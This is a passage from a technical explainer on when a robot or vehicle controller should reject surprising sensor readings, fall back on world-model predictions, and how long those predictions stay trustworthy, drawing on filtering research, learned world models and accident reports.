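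$$P(M \ge \mu + n\sigma) \le \frac{1}{1+n^2}.$$

With $n = 5$ the limit is 1/26, or 3.8%, which would allow almost 2,800 false rejections an hour.

A simple case reaches this limit. Suppose the corridor robot takes one frame in 26 in a dim storeroom, where the reconstruction error is always 0.040. Everywhere else the error is 0.0192. The average error is then 0.020 and the standard deviation is 0.004, so every storeroom image is five standard deviations above the average. A controller with its threshold at five standard deviations would reject all of these images, although the camera works perfectly.

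Most real distributions fall between these extremes, and the engineer cannot tell where from the number five alone, so they have to count false alarms on recorded data. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in 10 million takes 10 million good frames with no false alarms. That is 139 hours of driving, and more if neighbouring frames resemble each other. For a known difference such as the storeroom, setting a separate threshold for each place takes less work.

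### A bad sensor, a changed world or a wrong model

Even when a threshold's false-alarm rate is well measured, exceeding the threshold shows only that the observation does not match the model's prediction. If the sensor is faulty, the controller should ignore the reading. If the world has changed, the reading is the most valuable one available. If the world has not changed but the model is wrong about it, the controller should use the reading and give the model's predictions less weight.

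Statisticians have long distinguished the first two cases. An *additive outlier* is an error in the reading alone, while an *innovation outlier* is a real jump in the state. Ruckdeschel (2010) points out in *Optimally Robust Kalman Filtering at Work* that a filter should ignore additive outliers and follow innovation outliers as fast as possible, but cannot tell the two apart right after a suspicious reading. *Robust* filters are therefore designed to handle one kind or the other. In the simulations of *Robust Kalman tracking and smoothing with propagating and non-propagating outliers* (2012), one filter followed real jumps almost at once, and another was unaffected by spikes in the readings.

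Choosing the wrong kind of robust filter is worse than using an ordinary Kalman filter. Fisch, Eckley and Fearnhead (2020), in *Innovative And Additive Outlier Robust Kalman Filtering With A Robust Particle Filter*, note that after a real jump, a filter built to resist bad readings updates its estimate even less than an ordinary one. They argue that the belief after an outlier should have two peaks. When the beacon puts the robot at 18 metres instead of the predicted 10, the robot is probably near 10 if the beacon is wrong, and near 18 if a caretaker moved it. A single estimate of 14 metres would be wrong in both cases. Their filter keeps several explanations, each with its own Kalman filter, until later readings make one more likely than the rest.

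Research on world models often assumes that large prediction errors come from real changes or unfamiliar situations, not faulty sensors. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) treats a large prediction error as a sign that the agent is in an unfamiliar situation. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) infers a change when observation or reward errors are more than three standard deviations from their recent average. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) defines an anomaly as a change in the dynamics, such as a weaker motor or an unexpected contact, and combines the prediction error with a separate estimate of those dynamics. Yang's agent responds to the alarm by discarding old training data, which would be a mistake if the cause were a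 dirty lens.

Zollicoffer and colleagues make the opposite assumption in their sensor-rejection system. They support it with measurements in which surprise rose as they added noise to the sensors, but other things cause surprise too. They acknowledge that an AI system cannot know which part of an observation is noise and which part it should act on.

### Surprise as news about the world

Three of the researchers who built that system had earlier used surprise to detect real changes. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) defines a novelty as a sudden, permanent change in how the world looks or behaves, not a one-off sensor error. It suggests that an agent respond by stopping for an operator or adapting its policy.

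Their detector needs no hand-set threshold. It treats an observation as normal if

$$\mathrm{KL}[q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}[q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_0)] - \mathrm{KL}[q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \,\|\, q(z_t \mid h_0, o_t)].$$

The left side is the surprise, and $h_0$ is an empty memory. The first term on the right measures how far the model's full belief is from a guess made with no information, and the last term measures how far it is from a belief based on the image alone. Suppose the surprise is 2 and the terms on the right are 12 and 3. The limit is $12 - 3 = 9$, so the image is normal. If an unexpected image raises the surprise to 9 and the last term to 6, the limit falls to $12 - 6 = 6$ and the detector flags a novelty.

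The experiments used MiniGrid (a small grid world with doors and keys), four Atari games and four simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control suite. The agents trained in the normal version of each environment, then played 300 episodes in each changed version. The researchers compared the bound with two other methods. One measured the difference between the images the world model generated from its prior and its posterior. The other, RIQN, applied CUSUM to the errors of five prediction models. The table shows the average delay error, in time steps, for some of the changes.

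| Change | Surprise bound | Image difference | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars become invisible | 0.01 or less | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Kangaroo: floors swapped | 9.9 | 85.2 | 166.3 |
| Boxing: one arm | 52.6 | 22.5 | 347.5 |
| Walker: heavy noise | 1.5 | 21.1 | 2.1 |
| Walker: higher friction | 5.9 | 2.0 | 13.6 |
| Quadruped: higher damping | 112.9 | 52.9 | 103.0 |

The bound was fastest in three of these six cases. It had a clearer advantage in false alarms, which stayed at or below 1% in every unchanged environment. RIQN's rates ranged from 17% to 43% in the Atari games and reached 68% in one control task, so some of its short delays may be false alarms that happened to come just after the change. Even a 1% rate would mean 720 false alarms an hour at 20 frames a second, although the published figure is only an upper limit.

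Changes visible in a single image were usually easy to detect. Higher damping, however, shows only in how the body moves over many steps. For the quadruped, surprise distinguished normal steps from changed ones barely better than guessing. Yang likewise found surprise at a single step too weak and noisy to rely on, and used the model's training loss instead.

The tests counted both added noise and altered friction as novelties, and the bound detected both. A detection therefore does not show whether a controller should reject an observation or act on it. By definition, a novelty is a permanent change, but the bound applies to one time step at a time and cannot show whether a change is permanent.

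A MiniGrid experiment produced the third case, a wrong model in an unchanged world. The agent had learned to walk through a door from left to right and had rarely seen its other side. When it later started on the right, the detector flagged the back of the door as novel. In a related test with a disabled goal, training the agent from both sides of the map raised the detector's accuracy from 49% to 91%. A robot that rejected every view it had rarely seen in training, including harmless ones like the back of a door, would stop using its camera wherever its model was weakest.

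The policy's confidence did not help in deciding when to reject an observation. Zollicoffer and colleagues found that the randomness of the policy's choices was only weakly related to the world model's surprise, so a policy can act decisively even when surprise is high.

### The pedestrian who steps out

Suppose a delivery vehicle with one camera is driving at 50 km/h along an empty street, and a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The model predicted an empty road, so the image has high surprise. If the controller rejects it, the policy receives the predicted image instead, which doesn't show the pedestrian. The next prediction also omits the pedestrian, so the next image is just as surprising and the controller rejects it too. At 20 frames a second, the vehicle travels only 70 centimetres during one rejected frame, but 14 metres if the controller rejects every frame for a full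 second.

The decision should depend on the loss from each mistake as well as on the score. Let $p$ be the probability that the image is accurate, given all the information available to the controller. The losses below are invented, in arbitrary units.

| Action | Cost if the image is accurate | Cost if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the image and steer around the pedestrian | 1 | 500 |
| Reject the image and continue | 10,000 | 0 |
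| Brake | 20 | 10 |

The expected losses are

$$L_{\text{steer}} = p + 500(1-p), \qquad L_{\text{continue}} = 10{,}000\,p, \qquad L_{\text{brake}} = 20p + 10(1-p).$$

If the probability $p$ that the image is accurate is 1%, the expected loss is 495 for steering, 100 for continuing and 10.1 for braking. Continuing is best only when $p$ is below 0.1%, steering only when it is above 96%, and braking everywhere in between. Without the option to brake, the controller would continue whenever $p$ was below 4.8%, accepting a much higher risk of hitting someone.

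These limits change with the situation. If a truck is following closely and braking has a loss of 200 in either case, continuing is best below 2% and steering is best above 60%. The content of the image matters even more. Rejecting a good image of an empty road does almost no harm, but a vehicle that braked for each of its 72 false alarms an hour would be unusable. A sensible compromise is to let a rejected image make the controller more cautious but never less. The policy then drives on the prediction, but the vehicle still slows down for an obstacle that appears only in the rejected image.

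### Evidence that separates the explanations

#### A second sensor

Another sensor can change $p$ greatly. Suppose the camera alone leaves $p$ at 50%, and a radar detects 95% of real pedestrians but reports an object in 2% of cases where there is none. If the radar reports an object, $p$ rises to 98%, and steering becomes the best choice. If it reports nothing, $p$ falls to 4.9%, but braking is still better than continuing because the radar misses 5% of pedestrians.

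The second sensor must measure the quantity in doubt. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. With only a colour camera, its safety system failed in 85% of trials. With an infrared camera as well, it succeeded in all 20 trials. A second colour camera would probably have given similar readings to the first without showing the temperature.

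Agreement among several sensors also doesn't prove that the one that disagrees is wrong. Li and colleagues introduced an offset in the base joint of a real robot arm, and none of the joint sensors registered it. Only the camera images disagreed with the model, and they were right. Using them to correct the commands reduced the error in reaching a target from 36–38 to 3–5.5 millimetres. A controller that rejected the images would have discarded its only evidence of the offset.

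Cross-checking also depends on what the controller does after it finds a disagreement. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes an Airbus A330 with three independent measurements of the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing. The flight computers normally averaged two of these, but if either deviated from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. In 2008, one faulty unit produced false spikes 1.2 seconds apart, which this rule could not handle. The computers pitched the aircraft down and at least 119 people were injured, although the other two units worked normally throughout. This was the only known case of the failure in over 28 million flight hours.

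#### Persistence

A brief error is gone by the next reading, while a real jump affects all the readings that follow. Ruckdeschel uses this difference to combine two filters. The first ignores outliers and normally supplies the estimate, and the second follows them. After a run of large innovations, five in Ruckdeschel's examples, the combined filter replaces its latest estimates with those of the second filter. *ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for a robot's dynamics. Its model accumulates evidence while the dynamics seem unchanged, and gives old data less weight once a lasting change becomes likely.

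Persistence does not distinguish a lasting fault from a lasting change, so six frames of glare would pass Ruckdeschel's test as a real jump. Some real changes also take a long time to appear. If a robot's speed changes slightly, its position may look normal for many steps. Fisch and colleagues handle this by reconsidering earlier states when new readings arrive.

Waiting for more readings can also be fatal. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The crash report by the NTSB, the US transport safety board, states that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly or slowed down for her. The software recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB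 Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, it then held back braking for a full second, a delay that Uber's engineers had added to avoid extreme manoeuvres after false alarms. At about 70 km/h, the car travelled about 20 metres in that second. The software had not rejected the sensor data, but the delay shows the danger of waiting for confirmation when the possible harm is this large.

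#### Physical plausibility

Some readings imply movements that are impossible or very unlikely. In the corridor example, the camera reading jumped from 8 centimetres right of centre to 40 centimetres left in half a second. To move that far, the robot would have had to turn towards the wall and travel sideways at almost one metre per second, nearly its full forward speed. Unless someone pushed the robot, a camera error is much more likely than a real movement.

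The same check supports accepting the image of the pedestrian. A person who appears at the edge of a parked van and moves at walking speed breaks no physical law, however surprising the image is. A figure that appears in the middle of an open road and vanishes in the next frame is much more suspicious. The check's limits must come from what objects can physically do, because limits based on what usually happened in the training data would just repeat the model's expectations.

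#### A test movement

The controller can also move the robot and check whether the readings change as expected. If the robot turns slightly, a person ahead shifts across the image, while a smear on the lens stays in the same place, and if the camera has frozen, the whole image stays the same.

Movement can reveal faults in the model or motors too. If a fault rotates every command by 10 degrees clockwise, a command to move 10 centimetres north ends 1.7 centimetres too far east, and a command to move 10 centimetres east ends 1.7 centimetres too far south. Li and colleagues look for such patterns by calculating how each possible fault would change the model's prediction and measuring how closely the residual matches that change. In their tests, this distinguished faulty from normal operation much better than the size of the residual did. However, the method relies on the camera being accurate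 and the robot moving.

A test movement needs time and free space. The corridor robot can usually stop and turn its camera. The delivery vehicle should brake first, which reduces the danger while more readings arrive.

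## How long a prediction can be trusted

When a controller rejects a reading, its prediction begins to drift from the true state. In the corridor, the drift grew by one centimetre per step. In a machine that can tip over, each error enlarges the next, so the prediction is usable for a much shorter time. Choi and colleagues' drone lasted only about 3 seconds without working gyroscopes. How long a prediction stays usable depends on the machine's dynamics at least as much as on the model's quality.

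### The error equation

Suppose a single number describes the state. The true state $x$ and the prediction $\hat{x}$ then change as follows:

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,u_t + d, \qquad \hat{x}_{t+1} = a\,\hat{x}_t + b\,u_t.$$

Here $u$ is the action and $d$ is whatever the model leaves out, such as the pull of a worn wheel. The factor $a$ describes what happens to a deviation if nobody acts. It persists if $a$ is 1, grows if $a$ is larger and dies away if $a$ is smaller. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the error $e = x - \hat{x}$:

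$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + d.$$

The action moves the true state and the predicted state by the same amount, so it cancels out of the gap between them. The controller receives only the prediction, which it can steer to any state, but it cannot shrink the gap. A balancing robot has an $a$ above 1, but it stays upright while its sensors work because feedback corrects every lean. In predictive mode, the controller balances the predicted robot while the real robot's state moves further from the prediction.

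After $n$ steps the error is

$$e_n = a^n e_0 + d\,\frac{a^n - 1}{a - 1},$$

or $e_0 + nd$ if $a$ is exactly 1. The table assumes a starting error of 0.1 metres, a model error of 0.02 metres per step and a tolerance of 1 metre.

| $a$ | Example | Error after 10 steps | Usable steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A cart that springs pull back to the middle of its track | 0.17 m | No limit, since the error settles at 0.2 m |
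| 1 | A wheeled robot in a corridor | 0.30 m | 45 |
| 1.1 | A robot balancing on two wheels | 0.58 m | 14 |

At 20 steps a second, 14 steps last 0.7 seconds. A better model helps the balancing robot only a little. Halving the model error to 0.01 metres doubles the usable time to 90 steps when $a$ is 1, but raises it only from 14 to 17 steps when $a$ is 1.1. Even a perfect model's predictions would be usable for only 24 steps, because the starting error alone grows tenfold in that time. Lowering $a$ from 1.1 to 1.05 gives 21 steps with the original model. An engineer can often lower $a$ by using a second sensor. For example, if a drone's gyroscopes still work when its camera fails, a fast inner control loop can use them to keep the drone level, so only its position drifts.

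In practice $d$ is rarely constant. If the model uses slightly wrong values $\hat{a}$ and $\hat{b}$, each step adds an error of $(a-\hat{a})\hat{x}_t + (b-\hat{b})u_t$. If the model's estimate of the effect of steering is off by 5%, a 4-centimetre correction adds 2 millimetres of error, and a 40-centimetre correction adds 2 centimetres. Predictions can therefore be trusted for longer when the robot makes smaller corrections.

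A state with several quantities can also drift faster than any one of them would alone. An error of 0.05 m/s² in a vehicle's acceleration builds up into an error in speed, which builds up into an error in position. The position is off by 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and by 10 metres after 20.

### A bound for learned models

A neural network has no single factor $a$. Its place is taken by the *Lipschitz constant* $L$, the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two states that receive the same action. If the model's one-step error never exceeds $\epsilon$, then

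$$e_{k+1} \le L\,e_k + \epsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_k \le L^k e_0 + \epsilon\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} L^i.$$

This is the earlier recursion written as an inequality. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves it for a starting error of zero, using the $L$ of the true dynamics. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) proves the same formula using the $L$ of the learned model.

The first version requires $\epsilon$ to hold at states the model predicts, where nobody has measured anything, while the second requires it to hold only at states the machine visits, which a test recording can cover. The second version also uses the $L$ of the learned network, which an engineer can bound by examining the network, whereas the true dynamics are usually unknown.

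Both versions are often too loose to use, because $L$ is set by the worst single step anywhere. Suppose a robot arm moves freely for 19 steps, during which errors persist without growing, and touches an object in one step, which multiplies the error by 1.5. With a model error of 0.02 metres per step, the arm's prediction is off by at most 0.6 metres after 20 steps. The bound, however, applies $L = 1.5$ to every step and comes to 133 metres. A bound larger than the room cannot be used to judge whether a movement is safe. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) describes an $L$ above 1 as normal for chaotic systems and for robots that handle objects, so the problem is common. The bound is most useful when $L$ is below 1, since the error can then never exceed $\epsilon/(1-L)$ plus what remains of the starting error.

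It also assumes that errors are measured in meaningful units. The distance between two latent states isn't in metres, and a small distance may correspond to a large difference in position.

### When some readings still arrive

Glare often flickers, and a gate may accept some readings and reject others. Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues studied this case in 2004, in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*. They assumed that each reading reaches the filter with probability $\lambda$, independently of the others. For an unstable linear system they proved that there is a critical value of $\lambda$. Above it the filter's expected squared error stays bounded, and below it the expected squared error can grow without limit. The critical value is at least

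$$1 - \frac{1}{a^2},$$

where $a$ is now the growth factor of the fastest-growing part of the state.

Censi (2009), in *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations*, gives a short derivation for a single quantity. The probability that exactly $j$ readings in a row have gone missing is $\lambda(1-\lambda)^j$. Over those $j$ steps the squared error grows by a factor of about $a^{2j}$. The average squared error therefore contains the sum

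$$\lambda\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\left[a^2(1-\lambda)\right]^j,$$

which is finite only if $a^2(1-\lambda)$ is below 1. Solving for $\lambda$ gives the formula above. If we average the absolute error instead of the squared error, $a^2$ becomes $a$ and the critical value is lower.

| $a$ | Critical share, squared error | Critical share, absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 9% | 5% |
| 1.1 | 17% | 9% |
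| 1.25 | 36% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 56% | 33% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |

Sinopoli and colleagues simulated a system with a growth factor of 1.25, for which the critical arrival rate is 36%. The error grew dramatically when 30% of the readings arrived, but not when 40% did.

The formula gives the exact critical value for most systems, as Mo and Sinopoli (2010) proved in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*. Its value is too low for some systems in which several parts of the state grow equally fast. Suppose two quantities double at every step, one also changes sign each time, and a single sensor measures their sum. Readings from even-numbered steps reveal only the sum of the two starting values, and readings from odd-numbered steps reveal only the difference. The filter needs some of each, so the critical share is 94% rather than the 75% the formula gives.

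Censi warns against treating the critical value as a point at which the filter's behaviour suddenly changes. The average error becomes infinite because of rare, very long gaps between readings, and the choice of average is partly a matter of convention. A share of arriving readings above the critical value does not guarantee safety, because the average error can be finite but still large. With $a = 1.1$ and 20% of readings arriving, the expected squared prediction error is at least 31 times what one step of random disturbance adds. With 50% arriving, it is at least 2.5 times that amount.

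#### Why long gaps are worse

Rejected readings do more harm when they come in a row. In the balancing robot example, assume every accepted reading brings the error back to 0.1 metres. Ten isolated rejections would then each raise the error to 0.13 metres, while ten consecutive rejections would raise it to 0.58 metres.

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2014), in *Kalman Filtering over Gilbert-Elliott Channels*, analyse a sensor that switches at random between working and failing. It fails with probability $p$ at each working step and recovers with probability $q$ at each failed step, so in the long run it works for a share $q/(p+q)$ of the time. To keep the expected squared error bounded, the sensor must satisfy

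$$a^2(1-q) < 1.$$

This condition depends on the recovery rate but not on the share of readings that arrive. Suppose a sensor for the balancing robot works 80% of the time, but its outages last ten steps on average. Then $q$ is 0.1, the left side is 1.09, and the expected squared error grows without limit. The error would stay bounded if only 20% of the readings arrived, but at random moments. An engineer comparing sensors should therefore check how long their outages last before checking how often they work.

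These results assume that the gaps in the readings are unrelated to the filter's own error. A gate breaks this assumption, because once the prediction has drifted far enough, the gate rejects correct readings too and prolongs the outage. A Kalman filter's gate widens until it eventually accepts correct readings again, but a fixed threshold on a world model's surprise may keep rejecting them indefinitely.

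### What one-step accuracy leaves out

Developers usually train a dynamics model to predict one step ahead from a true state, but in predictive mode the model starts from its own earlier predictions. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a paper on quadrotor control, traces compounding error to this difference. The predicted state may also lie outside the training data, where the model is less accurate, so $d$ can grow along with $e$.

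In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert and Pister (2022) varied the system, the data collection and the model training, using simulated and real data. The system's dynamics influenced the size and shape of the long-term error most. This agrees with the balancing example, where halving the model error let the prediction be trusted for three more steps.

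Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion World Model*, measured how the length of imagined futures affects policies that learn partly from them. They compared one-step models with a diffusion model that generates a whole sequence of future states at once. With one-step models, the policies' scores collapsed as the imagined sequences grew longer. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a clear drop between one step and five. With the diffusion model, scores did not fall even at 31 steps. Across nine simulated walking and running tasks, policies that learned from the diffusion model performed 44% better.

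However, that model cannot take over as it is in predictive mode. Its inputs are the current state, the first action and a target score, but not the later actions, so it cannot predict where a particular series of steering commands will lead. A more suitable model would take the last accepted observation and every action since then, and predict the present state directly, without predicting the states in between. *Beyond Myopic World Models* analyses direct prediction. With $L = 1.1$ and a one-step error of 0.02 metres, the error bound for step-by-step prediction reaches 1.15 metres after 20 steps. Direct prediction has the tighter bound if its error at 20 steps is smaller than that. But each extra step makes the function harder to learn, so the difficulty moves from operation to training.

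#### High scores with poor predictions

An agent can control a machine well with a model that predicts badly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three world models (DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM) on simple simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart. Each model predicted from the start of a recorded episode, using only the recorded actions. They then scored how closely the predicted latent state matched the one the model computed from the real observations, where 100% is perfect agreement and 0% is no better than always guessing the average.

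The table shows some of their results for the pole on a cart. In two rows, the model received a single image, and it received the true velocities only at the start of each prediction.

| Model | Input | Agreement after 10 steps | Agreement after 30 steps | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | Image and velocity | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
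| LeWM | True state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM | Image and velocity | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 earned almost the same reward in both rows, although in one of them its predictions were nearly worthless after 30 steps (0.3 or 0.6 seconds of simulated time; the paper gives both figures). The poor predictions did not matter because new observations corrected the agent at every step, but they would matter in predictive mode. Across 30 tasks, a larger version of TD-MPC2 showed no correlation between reward and prediction accuracy, so good driving with working cameras is not evidence that a car can drive without them.

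LeWM is the opposite case, with accurate predictions but a low reward. According to Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, swinging up the pole requires planning over more than 30 steps.

Models that worked from images predicted worse than models that received the true state, partly because a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. With three images and no velocities, agreement after 10 steps was 29.6% for TD-MPC2 and 96.7% for LeWM. The latent states represented positions quite accurately but velocities less so, and a wrong velocity shifts the predicted position further at every step. The errors were largest at high speeds, so the usable time will probably be shorter for a fast vehicle, even before allowing for the greater distance it covers.

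### Disturbances that no prediction contains

More training cannot remove errors caused by unforeseeable events, such as a gust of wind or a person opening a door. At best, it can teach the model how widely the outcomes vary.

In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) simulated a car driving at one metre per second near a circular obstacle. A hidden fault reversed its steering at random moments. The world model learned from 4,000 recorded drives, but the camera images never showed the fault, so the same image and command could lead to a left or right turn. A safety filter replaced any command that it predicted would end in a collision.

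When the filter judged commands by the average predicted outcome, 11.4% of the test drives failed. Seo and Bajcsy's method, LUCID, instead assumes the worst outcome that is still plausible, and 3.8% failed. In a second test, where a hidden force pushed the car by up to 0.3 metres per second along each axis, the failure rate was 21.8% with the average outcome and 2.1% with LUCID. The filter that used the average classified about a third of the unsafe states as safe.

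Deciding which outcomes are plausible is the difficult part. A learned model can assign a high probability to a latent state that matches no real situation, and a controller that guarded against every such state would hardly move. LUCID excludes states that look unlike the training data, and sets its limits from 1,000 further recorded drives. As a safety filter on a real robot arm, it reduced failures from 44% to 13%. When it selected among actions that another policy proposed, successes rose from 35% to 70%.

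The robots in these tests kept receiving images, so the results don't show how long a machine could continue without them. They do suggest that a controller in predictive mode should plan for a bad outcome instead of the average one. But the worst-case prediction includes only kinds of disturbance that occurred in the training data. If nobody stepped out of a side door in the recordings, the prediction won't include someone doing so.

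### Policies that exploit the model's errors

A planner that compares many possible actions tends to pick ones that the model overrates. Suppose 100 possible paths all pass 50 centimetres from an obstacle, and the model's estimate of each distance has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The path that looks best will appear to have about 75 centimetres of clearance. The planner may then choose a speed that would be safe with 75 centimetres of clearance but is too fast for 50.

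The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the problem gets worse the more an agent plans inside a flawed model. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) notes that researchers have seen learned controllers exploit errors that compound over several steps, and have devised many heuristics to counter this. A working sensor limits the damage because the next reading reveals the error. In predictive mode, the controller has no trusted reading to correct it, so the next plan starts from the same overly optimistic prediction.

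Wang and colleagues add that even a model useful over a short horizon can't rule out harm beyond it. During an outage it's safer to choose from a few simple manoeuvres that the engineer has tested than to let a planner search freely.

### Imagined states that look plausible

A controller could still use predictions safely if it could detect when they went wrong. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) show in *MEND* why this is difficult. They define a *latent hallucination* as a predicted state that the machine could not have reached from its previous state with the action it took. In one of their examples, a world model predicted a simulated agent's progress through a maze without receiving new images. By step 17, the model placed the agent in a part of the maze that the agent never visited, but the predicted image looked normal and showed no sign of the error.

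Alrasheed and colleagues trained a second network to recognise valid changes from one latent state to the next. Like a diffusion model, it learned by removing random noise from real examples, so it can compute a correction for any predicted state. A large correction indicates a hallucination. The network learned from roughly 500 recorded episodes and needed no examples labelled as errors.

They tested the network on two simulated navigation tasks, counting the less accurate half of the world model's predictions as wrong. Given one correct and one wrong prediction, the network gave the wrong one the higher score 80% of the time in the first task and 69% in the second. Guessing would give 50%. The network was also fairly good at finding which parts of the image were wrong, even late in a long prediction. It is accurate enough to help an engineer look for weaknesses in a model, but not to decide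 whether a vehicle may keep driving.

The suggested corrections also made the predictions slightly more accurate. The table shows the average error in the first task, in the units of the latent state.

| Steps predicted | Error without correction | Error with correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.770 | 1.626 | 8.2% |
| 5 | 2.370 | 2.237 | 5.6% |
| 9 | 2.830 | 2.732 | 3.5% |

The uncorrected error grew by about 0.115 per step between steps 5 and 9. The correction at step 9 reduced the error by 0.098, so it extended the usable time by less than one step.

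Alrasheed and colleagues explain that the gain is small because a correction can move an impossible state back to a possible one but cannot distinguish between possible states. If the corridor robot is 30 centimetres left of its predicted position, the predicted position is still somewhere a robot could be. Ordinary drift is mostly of this kind, so a plausibility check will often miss it. The check also compares each prediction with the previous state, which in predictive mode is itself a prediction, so a predicted path that starts in the wrong place and then follows normal movement can pass.

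### Setting a time limit

The controller can't measure its own drift during an outage, so it needs a time limit that the engineer sets in advance. *A Framework for Checkpointing and Recovery of Hierarchical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sridhar, Ivanov and colleagues, 2022) calculates this limit from an error bound. After an alarm, the machine runs its model forward from a state saved before the false readings could have begun, as DeLorean does. The limit is reached when the error bound equals the largest error the machine can tolerate, and the machine then makes a safe stop.

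The recovery method was tested on a simulated wheeled robot whose position readings were shifted by 5 metres for 1.75 seconds at a time. The recovered estimate stayed near the true position, while an extended Kalman filter followed the false readings. The filter had no gate to reject readings far from its prediction, so the comparison is little evidence of how the method would do against a well-built filter.

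For a learned model such a bound is usually too loose, and it is better to measure the error directly:

1. Choose the tolerance in physical units. If the corridor robot has 50 centimetres to the wall and its normal steering error is 10, the tolerance is 40 centimetres.
2. Drive the machine in the conditions it will meet, with the sensors recording but hidden from the controller. The controller has to act on its predictions during these runs, because its actions affect the error of a learned model. A simulator or an empty hall with a person at the emergency stop will do.
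3. Start each run from the state the controller would really have after an alarm. If a detector needs half a second to notice a false reading, the starting error should include what that reading did in the meantime, or the prediction should start from an older saved state.
4. Note the last step at which the error was still within the tolerance, and sort the runs by this number.
5. Take a value near the bottom of the list, not the average. Subtract the time that detection takes, if the runs started from an older saved state, and the time the machine needs to stop.

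Suppose an engineer makes 199 test runs at 20 steps a second and wants at most a 1% chance that the error exceeds the tolerance before the system has stopped. If a real outage resembles the test runs, its usable time is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 200 when added to theirs. The probability that it is shorter than the second-shortest test run is therefore at most 2 in 200, or 1%. If that run stayed within tolerance for 62 steps, and detection takes 10 steps and stopping takes 24, then predictive mode may last the remaining 28 steps, or 1.4 seconds. The middle run might have stayed within tolerance for 140 steps, but a limit based on it would be too long for half of all outages.

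This calculation needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but the runs must be independent. A hundred overlapping stretches of one drive share the same floor, light and tyre pressure, so they provide much less evidence than a hundred separate drives. Seo and Bajcsy deal with the same problem by taking only the worst value from each recorded drive. With fewer than 99 runs, even the shortest one cannot support a 1% claim.

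The 1% risk applies to each outage that lasts as long as the limit. A machine with ten such outages a day could exceed its tolerance about once in ten days, so machines with frequent outages need a stricter target and more runs. Setting separate limits for different speeds requires enough runs at each speed.

The measured errors also show how to extend the time a prediction can be trusted. If the error grows by about the same amount at each step, a better model will help. If it grows by about the same percentage, the machine's own instability is causing the growth, and an extra sensor will help more than a better model.

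Rare events need their own time limit because they will hardly appear in 199 runs. If the nearest side door is 1.2 metres from the robot's path, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second can reach the path in 0.8 seconds. The robot should use the shorter of the two limits, or drive slowly enough that a collision would do no harm.

### Disagreement among several models

A fixed limit on how long to trust predictions does not account for how accurate a particular prediction is. A common way to estimate this is to use an *ensemble*, a group of models that learn the same task from different random starting points or different parts of the data. If their predictions diverge, at least some must be wrong. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists ensembles and short prediction horizons among the useful remedies for compounding error, but judges that no remedy eliminates it.

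Disagreement between models mainly reveals a lack of training data, because models tend to make different predictions where they have little data. It does not reveal an error that all the models share. Suppose five models of the corridor robot were all trained before its wheel wore down. After 25 seconds, their predictions might lie within 2 centimetres of each other while the real robot is 50 centimetres away, touching the wall. Unpredictable events cause the same problem. If a person ahead may step left or right, five models that each predict the average will all predict that the person stays in the middle.

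Disagreement between the models is therefore not a reliable warning by itself. Strong disagreement is a good reason to end predictive mode early, but agreement should never extend it beyond the measured limit. To estimate how reliable the warning is on a particular machine, the engineer takes the test runs in which the error exceeded the tolerance soonest and counts those in which the models disagreed strongly while there was still time to stop.

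## Returning to the sensor, or stopping safely

Most outages end before the time limit, when the glare passes or the signal comes back. Before returning to the sensor, the controller must detect that it works again. Drift makes this difficult, because the controller compares each reading with a prediction that has become inaccurate during the outage.

### Lock-out

Suppose the robot with the radio beacon drives along a wet floor at one metre per second and gets one reading per second. Its filter has a prediction variance of 1, a sensor variance of 4 and process noise of 0.2, as before. The beacon then fails for 50 readings. The wheels slip, so the robot covers 16 centimetres less per step than the model predicts, and by the end of the outage the prediction is 8 metres off. For simplicity, assume the first new reading is exactly right, so its innovation is 8 metres.

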